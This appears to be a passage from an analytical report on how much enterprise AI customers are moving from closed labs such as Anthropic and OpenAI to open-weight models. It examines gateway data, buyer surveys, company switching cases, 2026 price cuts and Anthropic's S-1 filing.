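Growth in the total can also hide work that has moved. If one company moves its support system from Claude to DeepSeek while another doubles its use of Claude, Anthropic's tokens may not change. In Vercel's data, three in four teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. But a team's mix also changes when it upgrades from one Claude model to the next, or when it keeps all its old work on Claude and starts something new on Kimi.

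Much of the change is probably new versions replacing old ones. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life on Vercel's gateway is six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

Google probably lost existing work to open-weight models. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24.0% in June to 10.7% in July. The total grew, but Google still processed about 29% fewer tokens. In personal-assistant apps, its share fell by more than half while DeepSeek's more than tripled. For every 100 tokens that customers used in June, Google processed about 7 fewer in July and DeepSeek about 17 more. So even if everything Google lost went to DeepSeek, more than half of DeepSeek's growth came from somewhere else. One or two large apps could account for a change this sudden, in which case it would be weak evidence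 about the average customer.

It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3 took work from closed models such as Claude and GPT. Vercel describes the demand for K3 as "new rather than diverted" because older Kimi models lost little traffic after its release, but that shows only that little of K3's traffic came from those models. To rule out a shift from Claude or GPT, Vercel would have to look at what K3's users were doing before they adopted it.

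When customers of Anthropic's most expensive model wanted to save money in August, many stayed with Anthropic. Nine in ten teams that had used Claude Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to the cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, but Anthropic's total share fell only from 65% to 64%. This fits Lisk's estimate that customers who leave one closed model mostly go to another. Cheaper closed models can therefore help a lab keep its customers, though at a lower price per token.

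Customers who change models still have to rewrite prompts and repeat tests, so Vercel goes too far in arguing that nothing locks them in because the change takes one line of code. But heavy users have arranged their software to work with many models. Constellation Research reports that teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly use one model on average, those making 100,000 to 1 million use eight, and those making more than 10 million use 35. A team that uses 35 models can switch models one task at a time, without ever having to decide whether to leave Anthropic entirely.

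### Use that escapes the counts

Like the gateways, Ramp misses models that companies run on their own machines. It might see a bill for rented servers, but could not tell what they were running. Specialist inference providers also handle a great deal of open-weight traffic directly. Constellation Research cites Fireworks' claim that it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which is nearly five times OpenRouter's total in July. Together AI claims more than 400 trillion a month. Gateways pass some of their requests on to such providers, so these figures overlap with the gateways' figures. Fireworks says more than 95% of its traffic goes to models that customers have specialised with their own data. A closed lab would find that traffic harder to win back than ordinary requests.

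Large parts of the market for closed models are hidden too. Many programmers use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex through a subscription, and Taboga argues that in such products the subscription, not the price per token, sets the commercial terms. Ramp's data include the subscription fee but not the number of tokens used, and the gateways usually record neither. Large companies often buy closed models under their own contracts, either from the developer or as part of a much larger deal with a cloud company. Ramp's data omit many of those companies, and a cloud bill may not list AI separately.

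Suppose a company's programmers use 10 billion tokens a month through Claude subscriptions, its own servers process 5 billion with Qwen, and one of its apps sends 1 billion to DeepSeek through Vercel. Open-weight models process 37.5% of the company's tokens, but 100% of the tokens in Vercel's data. Most of the company's AI spending that Ramp records might go to Anthropic.

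## Surveys of buyers and accounts from companies that switched

Surveys can cover AI use that gateways and payment records miss, and can record buyers' reasons for staying or leaving. Two investment firms with stakes in closed labs, Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, publish yearly surveys of large companies.

### What large companies told two investors

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 American decision-makers in September for Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November. Together, the respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter.

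Menlo puts open-weight models at 19% of the tokens that American companies use and 4% of what they spend on models. A year earlier the figures were 11% and 6%, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Open-weight models gained share of use but lost share of spending because their average price fell by about two-thirds, to 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed models. Use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold over the year and use of closed models 12.1-fold, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Because closed use also grew so fast, most of the open-weight growth was probably new work rather than work moved from closed models.

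Some of these numbers must be based on more than the survey, because the respondents' $4 billion is only about 2% of the $177 billion a year that Menlo estimates companies spend on deploying AI.

Menlo also finds large shifts between closed labs. Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Google may still have earned more from these customers than before. Total API spending had to grow only 2.3-fold to offset Google's lower share, and Menlo estimates that AI deployment spending as a whole grew 5.4-fold.

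In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had done neither, according to BigDATAwire. Of the teams that made either change, one in seven switched provider. In Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024), companies said they had moved to a new model for security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and wider capabilities (41%). Some of them moved from one closed model to another, such as from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both surveys predate the surge in open-weight use in 2026.

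*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives by Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The executives' companies were all among the world's 2,000 largest public companies and had revenue of at least $500 million. An outside firm chose the executives from its own database, and Wang and colleagues warn that the sample may lean towards companies that are ahead in using AI.

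More than a third of the companies preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since March 2024. They gave three main reasons: closed models were improving quickly, the companies lacked AI specialists, and they thought closed models were better for data security. The rest, up to two-thirds, either preferred open models or had no strong preference. Executives also said the full costs of using the two kinds of model were converging.

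Wang and colleagues write, "Switching costs are rising, reinforcing the advantage of early enterprise footholds." As evidence, they report that many of OpenAI's customers still used older models, often because they had adopted them early and the models "work well enough". Only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 in production, while 75% of Anthropic's had one of its two leading models of the time.

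This is weak evidence of rising switching costs. A company whose old model works well enough may have no reason to switch, even if switching were free. Other answers in the same survey suggest that leaving was becoming easier. Companies were doing less fine-tuning and relying more on prompts and on sending different tasks to different models. The share with three or more model families in testing or production rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year. Switching costs may well be rising as companies build more complicated agents, but researchers would have to measure the hours or money spent on similar switches in different years to show it.

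### Why the surveys disagree about who leads

Each investor ranked a company it had invested in first. Andreessen Horowitz estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models, while Menlo put Anthropic's share of API spending at 55%. Andreessen Horowitz left out startups that make AI coding tools, which use Claude heavily. This explains the difference better than timing does, because Menlo already ranked Anthropic first in 2025.

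Other surveys make the evidence harder to interpret. According to SaaStr, Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 companies on which models they used and planned to keep using. The publication VentureBeat surveyed organisations with at least 100 employees for its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), and counted customers of Google's cloud service together with users of Google's Gemini models.

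| Survey (2026) | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, January | Companies with the lab's models in production | 78% | 44% | – |
| Enterprise Technology Research, March | Companies using the models and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | – |
| Menlo, September | Share of API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| VentureBeat, September | Companies using the supplier for AI in production | 41% | – | 68% |

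Anthropic's gain is the clearest evidence here that business customers can move, although adding a supplier is much easier than removing one. In Enterprise Technology Research's data, Anthropic's share rose from 21% to 48% in twelve months, while OpenAI's fell from 62% to 56%. Most of the companies that adopted Claude must therefore have been new to AI or have kept OpenAI as well.

### Companies that moved work to open-weight models

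The American telecoms company AT&T is the best-documented large case. Its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, told the New York Times that open-weight models handled 20% of the company's AI use in May 2026 and 40% by September. The article, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026), reports that AT&T adapts these models to transcribe calls and help with customer service. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and aims to raise the open-weight share to 70% within a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026).

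Developers still use closed models for the hardest programming. At AT&T, they generate code with the most advanced models but can use cheaper open-weight ones to summarise code that colleagues have already submitted. Mark Austin, an AT&T vice president, described this division to The Information, which Gergely quotes in *The Pulse*.

AT&T's reported savings range from 56% to 90% because they refer to different things. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that the company cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, with a 2% loss of quality, after it began using software that sends simpler requests to cheaper models. Tan reports savings of "up to 80%" on AI costs, and Dow Jones' *AT&T Doesn't Fear the 'Token Future'* reports 80% to 90% "in certain applications". Savings that large probably don't apply to the whole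 bill. If the 40% of work that moved to open-weight models had cost as much per token as the rest, moving it could have cut the total by at most 40%, even if those models were free.

Holmes reports in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* that AT&T also plans to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat. The labs would keep their current revenue from this spending, but it would stop growing. If AT&T doubles its use of AI while closed models' share of that use falls from 60% to 30%, closed models will do as much work as before.

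The dating app Tinder began sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models because its use of AI was growing so fast. In January it expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, based on its usage at the time. By July it was on course for $10 million a year, and its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he didn't want to see another tenfold increase. He considers OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so an open-weight model that caught up with them could take over most of that work.

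Lindy, a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, left Anthropic more completely. Its Anthropic bill had grown larger than the payroll for its roughly two dozen employees. In June 2026 its founder, Flo Crivello, announced that Lindy had moved all its customer traffic from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which was "just 10x cheaper" and saved the company millions of dollars, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). If the old bill was $5 million a year, a tenfold price difference would save $4.5 million, enough to pay for a lot of rewriting and testing. Lindy's own programmers may still use a closed model.

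The cost of closed models threatened the business of Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June, then became positive again after the company built its own model on Kimi K3. At minus 50%, Harvey spent $1.50 for each dollar of revenue, so it had to cut that cost by a third to break even.

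According to Gergely, Uber and Pinterest also report large savings. Uber cut its cost per AI session by 52%, but it made several changes at once, including storing repeated prompts and asking models to reason less. Its total AI spending has been flat since March because use has grown. In Uber's comparison of code reviews, the most expensive open-weight model cost 30 cents per review, while closed models cost 50 cents to $2.50. Pinterest says its open-weight models, which it trains further on its own data, cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. Gergely takes this to mean that work that once cost Pinterest $100 now costs $8, but Pinterest was comparing prices, not reporting a fall in its own bill.

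### The work behind a switch

These savings are in running costs and exclude the staff time spent on switching. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, describes an October 2026 survey in which VentureBeat asked about that time. Of the respondents, who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year while keeping the rest of the system.

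| Result of replacing the model | Share of those that did so |
|---|---|
| Almost no extra work | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model at least as good as the old one | 55% |
| Had to rework the application, or went back to the old model | 45% |

These answers fit the experiments on moving prompts and harnesses. But VentureBeat didn't ask why companies changed models or whether the new one was cheaper, and its question covers upgrades from the same developer as well as moves to a rival. The 70% therefore measures how hard it is to change models, and only part of that difficulty makes it harder for a customer to leave its supplier.

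Some companies avoid customising their models so that they can switch models more easily. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent, which improved its accuracy but not enough. It later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it would have to repeat the work with every new model. Pinterest does customise its models, and its low costs depend on them. Customising can also make companies dependent on outside partners. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners to do it.

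Fast progress discourages long commitments of any kind. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the cryptocurrency company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. A buyer who thinks this way will avoid long contracts with a closed lab but also hesitate to spend months moving to an open-weight model that may soon be out of date.

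### Why other companies held back

Comment.io, a startup that makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents, stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI because of quality. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if the company then had to spend two or three more weeks fixing mistakes. The company was only weeks old and had built almost nothing around Claude or GPT that it would have lost by leaving, so its choice is good evidence of a real preference. One startup can't represent all new customers, though. Gordner also said that both labs were selling subscriptions at a large discount to attract customers, and that he would look at open-weight models when the discounts ended. Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts such low early prices, but Gordner expects to be free to leave when prices rise.

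Setting up an open-weight model takes staff and equipment that many companies lack. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, said a company has to decide which model to use, how to host it and where to start. Tanium was testing Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, and found it as good as closed models on some tasks. In VentureBeat's September survey, 81% of companies with AI in production said the chips they used were idle at least half the time, though this is more a reason to avoid self-hosting than to avoid open-weight models.

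Smartsheet, which makes project management software, uses mostly Anthropic and Amazon models. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, said the company might send simple tasks to open-weight models in future, and that most software companies were probably considering them as protection against price changes at the closed labs. SmartBear, which makes software-testing tools, had another motive for trying them. It worried that a closed lab might launch a competing product.

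Liability matters most to companies that sell AI to others. If Tanium puts an open-weight model into its security software and the model causes a breach, customers will blame Tanium. Kaur was still working out what rules the company would need. Buying the model through a cloud company could cover some of this risk, but would shrink the price advantage.

Companies cite security as a reason to choose either closed or open-weight models. The executives in Andreessen Horowitz's survey gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models, and about 80% were comfortable using a lab's own service directly, up from about 40% in 2024. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system on open-weight models so that sensitive data stays on private machines, and its customers' data never goes to an outside frontier model. Both choices can be reasonable, because the safer option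 may depend on whether a company has staff with the skills to run a model itself.

### The Chinese origin of many models

Menlo estimates that Chinese models receive 89% of what American companies spend on open-weight models, and that Kimi alone receives 61%. A company that rules out Chinese models gives up most of the popular choices. AT&T studies Chinese models but uses Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron instead. It still reached 40%, so avoiding Chinese models doesn't prevent a large move to open-weight models, at least for tasks such as transcribing calls. The restriction would matter more for difficult work, because the best American open-weight model trails the closed labs by about twice as long as Kimi does.

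Running a Chinese model in the United States removes only some of the worries about its origin. It keeps data out of China, as Quartz (2026) notes. It doesn't remove any bias or hidden weakness in the weights, though Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear thinks political bias is unlikely to affect technical jobs such as choosing which tool to call. It also doesn't change the developer's legal position. The US Commerce Department, for example, put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in 2025. Kaur said Chinese models tended to perform better but wasn't sure Tanium should offer them to its customers.

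Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that regulation could affect how widely companies use open-weight models. If the US government restricted Chinese models, companies that had built products on Kimi or Qwen would face switching costs too. Judging by VentureBeat's survey, replacing the model in one application might take weeks or months, and a company with many products would have much more work to do.

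### When customers had to stop using Claude

Customers that are forced to leave are useful evidence of how hard switching is, because they have to switch even if they would prefer to stay. According to Fortune (2026), JPMorgan removed Claude from the AI tools available to its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's licence, and Goldman Sachs had earlier made a similar decision. This kind of change is fairly easy, since an employee who loses one chat tool can open another.

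The US government's break with Anthropic affected much more complicated systems. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to move to another supplier.

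Officials wanted Anthropic gone at once but allowed six months, so they evidently thought an immediate replacement was impractical. The deadline was political, though, so it doesn't measure the work involved. Claude ran on classified networks, where any new model needs security approval before staff can use it. That approval can take longer than rewriting prompts, and open-weight models need it too. The Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI the same month, so at least some of the work was likely to go to another closed lab.

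Anthropic challenged the government in court. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Such disputes give businesses a reason to keep a second supplier ready, regardless of price. Quartz reports that a later dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export restrictions on the Mythos and Fable models led many businesses to look for alternatives, even though the government dropped the restrictions. Matan Grinberg, whose company Factory sells coding agents and software that chooses between models, says in Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026) that customers are "really scared" of committing to a single vendor. Grinberg benefits from that fear, but the events of 2026 gave customers good reason for it.

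### What buyers say and what they use

Menlo estimates that open-weight models have 19% of tokens, far below the 56% on Vercel's gateway in August or the 58% that Tan reports for OpenRouter's American users that month. Menlo's figure is closer to those from Databricks, whose customers include more established companies. Menlo and Vercel also disagree about the direction of spending, with Menlo's open-weight share falling over a year and Vercel's rising sharply over the summer. Both could be right, because Menlo includes large contracts that never pass through a gateway.

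Surveys may miss open-weight models inside the products companies buy, because buyers don't always know which models they are using. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of responding companies could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. A manager whose programmers use the coding tool Cursor might report using no open-weight models, although Cursor has built on a Chinese one.

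Answers about the number of suppliers can also mislead in the other direction. The 81% of large companies with three or more model families include companies that were only testing them. In the earlier Azure records, most firms with several models still relied on one for over 90% of their use.

Companies' plans to switch are less reliable evidence than surveys of buyers or accounts from companies that have switched. AT&T's executives have mentioned 60% in the coming months, 70% within a year, and 70% to 80% eventually. A large customer also has a reason to talk publicly about leaving, because Anthropic and OpenAI may offer better terms to keep it.

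Published accounts of switching overrepresent successes. Suppose 1,000 companies replace a model and 550 are satisfied, the same share as in VentureBeat's survey. If one in five satisfied companies talks to a journalist but only one in 50 of the others does, readers will see 110 good stories and nine bad ones. Companies that tested an open-weight model but never adopted it aren't included in the 1,000. Many of the people who praise these models in news articles, such as the heads of Atlas Cloud and Featherless, also sell access to them.

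NPR reports that many companies avoid publicising their use of Chinese models because the subject is politically sensitive, so some successes also go unreported. For example, a bank that saved millions with Kimi might not disclose it, while AT&T can talk freely about Gemma and Llama.

Consultants hear about failed and unfinished attempts that never reach the press. PwC's Likens told Kulp in August that open-weight models were one of the three subjects clients raised most. But Likens said of actual use, "I don't see it at scale at this point."

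## Prices, filings and share prices of AI suppliers

If open-weight models are weakening customer lock-in at closed labs, those labs should be charging or earning less than they otherwise would. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the second half of 2026. Anthropic also published detailed accounts before its November IPO, so outsiders can compare its price cuts with its revenue, costs and contracts.

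### Five price cuts

In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol (the most capable), Terra (the middle one) and Luna (the cheapest). About three weeks later, on July 30, it cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, as Moyo reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (2026). On August 21 it discounted Sol for three months, as VeitB announced in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

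Anthropic lowered its prices by releasing new versions of its models. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1. The price of Fable 5.1 appears in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. The last column of the table applies these prices to the support company from the first section, which sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back.

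| Model | Date (2026) | Old price per million tokens, input / output | New price | Support company's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 30 | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $5,500 to $4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 30 | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2,200 to $440 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 21 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $11,000 to $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | By early November | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | $10,000 to $8,000 |
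| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | November 9 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | $20,000 to $16,000 |

(The old Opus price follows from 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), which relays a CNBC report that Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5.)

OpenAI's customers paid less from the day of each price cut without changing their software, while Anthropic's customers first had to switch model versions and test the results. The support company would save $2,000 a month by moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. If the upgrade cost $45,000, as in the earlier example, the savings from the lower price alone would take almost two years to cover it.

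The discount on Sol applied to API use and prepaid credits, but didn't change the usage limits on OpenAI's ordinary subscriptions. It therefore went to customers who pay by the token, and an open-weight model is a closer substitute for them than for people who use ChatGPT itself. A temporary discount could also be the low price that precedes a price rise in Farrell and Klemperer's theory. Customers who keep upgrading haven't faced that rise so far. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later version, costs $2 and $10, half the discounted price.

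### Cheaper computing or tougher rivals

OpenAI said it was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently. *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving models by 20% and make token generation over 15% more efficient. The 20% saving matches Terra's price cut. But even if the two gains compound, the cost per token falls by only about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. OpenAI must have been earning a wide margin on Luna, found much larger savings on that model, or accepted a lower profit to win customers.

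Competition is the more likely explanation for most of Luna's cut, but it did not necessarily come from open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, two weeks before the cuts. But at $3 and $15, K3 competed with Sol, whose price OpenAI kept the same for another three weeks. Luna competed with models cheaper than K3, both open-weight and closed. Google also released three models in July and said the strongest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, cost less per task than K3 and other Chinese models.

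OpenAI seems to have had both groups in mind. Its announcement included a chart in which Luna cost about 5 cents per task and scored over 50 on an intelligence index. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored similarly but cost more. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than most leading models but scored only about 44.

Some customers were also spending more than they wanted to. In June, before K3 appeared, a consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A lab has reason to cut prices for such a customer even if the customer's only alternative is to use less AI.

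The price cut brought Luna a lot of use. Sacra reports that Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in the week ending August 18, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Luna now sells for a fifth of its old price, so OpenAI has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from it. Luna also costs less than a tenth of what K3 did, so customers who want a very low price no longer have to leave OpenAI to get one.

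Open-weight developers face the same pressure. Moonshot charged a third less for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October than it had for K3 in July.

### Does every open release cause a price cut?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that each major open-source release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Du collected 62 prices that developers charged between 2020 and 2026, and the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter in March 2026. Prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, and those of mid-priced models about every 1.5 years. Prices of the most expensive models showed no steady trend.

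Du then searched for a date when the trend changed and found one in May 2024, which Du interprets as the point when competition began to drive prices down. DeepSeek entered the market around that time with an open-weight model at 14 cents per million input tokens. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, so the date doesn't show whether prices fell because of open-weight competition or a closed lab's own progress. The evidence for a break at that date is also weaker than it looks, because Du tried many dates on 60 prices and kept the one with the strongest result. After the usual correction for such a search, Du's p-value of 0.005 becomes borderline.

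The claim about open releases has even less support, because Du does not list releases and the price cuts that followed them. Du's closest test compares the prices of reasoning models and other models. In late 2024, reasoning models cost 18.8 times as much as the others. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, they cost about half as much as the others. But Du used R1 as the reasoning model for early 2025, so the drop shows that R1 was cheap, not whether OpenAI lowered its prices. In the next quarter, when Du used OpenAI's o3, the ratio rose to 23.4.

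OpenAI's response to R1 was mixed. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, at $1.10 per million input tokens. Less than four weeks later, it launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million.

Du also attributes essentially all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper chips. If that is right, prices would have fallen a long way without any open-weight rivals. A fair test would be to choose a set of open and closed releases in advance, then check whether prices fell more in the following weeks for closed models similar to those releases than for dissimilar ones. Developers have rarely changed the price of an existing model, so there are few cases to study. OpenAI's cuts in July and August are among the first.

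### Anthropic's revenue and the $600 million

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, is dated October 26. It put revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion and the net loss at $80.7 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares, because accounting rules required the company to record the notes' rising value as a cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the same six months.

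An amended filing on November 2 added third-quarter figures. The table uses figures from Sacra and from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Some entries, including the first quarter's computing costs and operating loss, are calculated from totals.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
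| Growth from the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | – | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion that Anthropic recorded in the third quarter for matching its employees' donations to charity.

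In the amended filing, Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Lower prices explain very little of the slowdown in revenue growth. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

Lower prices had a larger effect on profit. Adding $600 million to both revenue and adjusted profit would raise the third-quarter margin from 15% to about 18%, close to the second quarter's 19%. This overstates the effect, because some customers would have used less at the old prices. Anthropic attributes the lower margin mainly to the $5 billion it spent on computing capacity under short-term deals, which cost much more than long-term ones. Both explanations can be right, since savings elsewhere may have offset part of the combined effect.

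The $600 million combines the lower prices of new model versions with discounts in individual contracts. Anthropic may have made either reduction because of competition from OpenAI or Kimi, or because its own costs were falling, so the figure is not an estimate of what open-weight models cost Anthropic. It leaves out customers who moved their work to another supplier, and it ends at September 30, before the cut to Fable's price.

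Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mostly to Anthropic's models. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If this explanation is right, Anthropic lost potential business mainly to another closed lab, as one would expect from Lisk's estimates of customer switching.

### Large customers with short commitments

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, meaning that customers from the earlier period together paid about nine times as much as before. This mostly reflects how fast AI use is growing, rather than customer loyalty. If 100 customers pay $1 each, and then 40 leave while the other 60 increase their spending to $15 each, revenue from the original group rises from $100 to $900 and net revenue retention is 900%. A software company whose customers each buy a fixed number of licences could keep all of them and report 100%.

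The largest customers have the most to gain from switching. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together provided 74% of revenue. The five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. They spent an average of roughly $700 million each that quarter, so one that saved a tenth of its bill would have about $70 million a quarter to spend on engineers. Their share may have fallen only because other customers' spending grew faster.

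Contracts do little to hold any of these customers. About 79% of revenue in the first nine months came from charges for use, which fall as soon as a customer sends fewer requests. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, equal to about eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Three months earlier the figure was about twelve weeks. By comparison, a company like SAS that licenses software by the year would have about 26 weeks of revenue under contract if its renewals were spread evenly. (Accounting rules let companies leave some short and usage-based contracts out of this total, so the true figure for Anthropic may be higher.)

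Anthropic is much more tightly bound to its own suppliers. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If customers moved much of their work to open-weight models, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the capacity it had reserved for them.

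These figures don't show how many customers stopped buying or how much work they moved elsewhere. They also don't show the cost of answering customers' requests, because, as Sacra notes, the computing costs cover other work too. A price far above that cost would suggest that customers have few good alternatives.

### Keeping customers without contracts

Since most customers can leave at short notice, closed labs try to make their products part of customers' daily work. Programmers who use Claude Code give it access to their company's code, connect it to their own tools and write reusable sets of instructions and scripts called Skills. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from June, argues that this integration protects Anthropic more than any lead on benchmarks. The analysts expected such leads to fade within six to twelve months but switching costs to last.

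Anthropic's next quarter partly tested that argument. Many users thought its models had fallen behind, and growth slowed sharply, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in three months. Integration may have kept existing work at Anthropic while some new work went elsewhere. Much of what customers build around Claude Code should also work with other agents, because Skills are mostly ordinary text and code, and OpenAI's and Google's models support the same standard for connecting tools.

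Stored context is harder to move to another supplier. Claude's projects and memories store background information for recurring tasks. A newer service, Claude Managed Agents, also runs the customer's agent on Anthropic's machines and stores the state of its work. The service costs 8 cents per active hour on top of tokens, so running an agent nonstop for 30 days would add only $57.60. A customer that uses the service doesn't have to build a harness, but would probably need to build or buy one before moving to Kimi.

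The labs also bundle their models with other features. Business customers can get Claude with tools for making documents and slides, and with links to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Enterprise plans start at $20 per person per month, and usage costs extra. A company that replaces Claude with an open-weight model must also replace these features or do without them. Taboga argues that closed labs earn higher margins on such complete systems than on the models inside them.

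Partners can also make it harder for customers to leave. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC builds it into projects for clients. If PwC built an insurer's claims process around Claude, the insurer might have to hire PwC again to change the model. But consultants and cloud companies can also sell competing models, and they profit from helping customers switch.

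Adding products can also drive customers away. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. OpenAI is also a closed lab and could one day compete with Spellbook in the same way. An open-weight model from an independent provider would carry less of that risk.

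Some closed labs also supply cheap alternatives to their own paid models. OpenAI designed its open-weight GPT-OSS models to run on modest hardware, including consumer graphics cards, and some of Google's Gemma models run on phones. Neither company earns anything directly when customers run these models on their own machines. But small open-weight models take customers from Chinese developers without giving away the labs' best models, and a company that starts with Gemma may later buy Gemini from Google.

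### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared financial market reactions to two Chinese open-weight releases. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but most of the reaction came days later, after investors had seen early usage figures and outside analyses. Taboga therefore measured price changes from the January 24 close to the January 27 close. Markets reacted immediately to Kimi K3, so the period measured for that release was July 15 to July 17, 2026.

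| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
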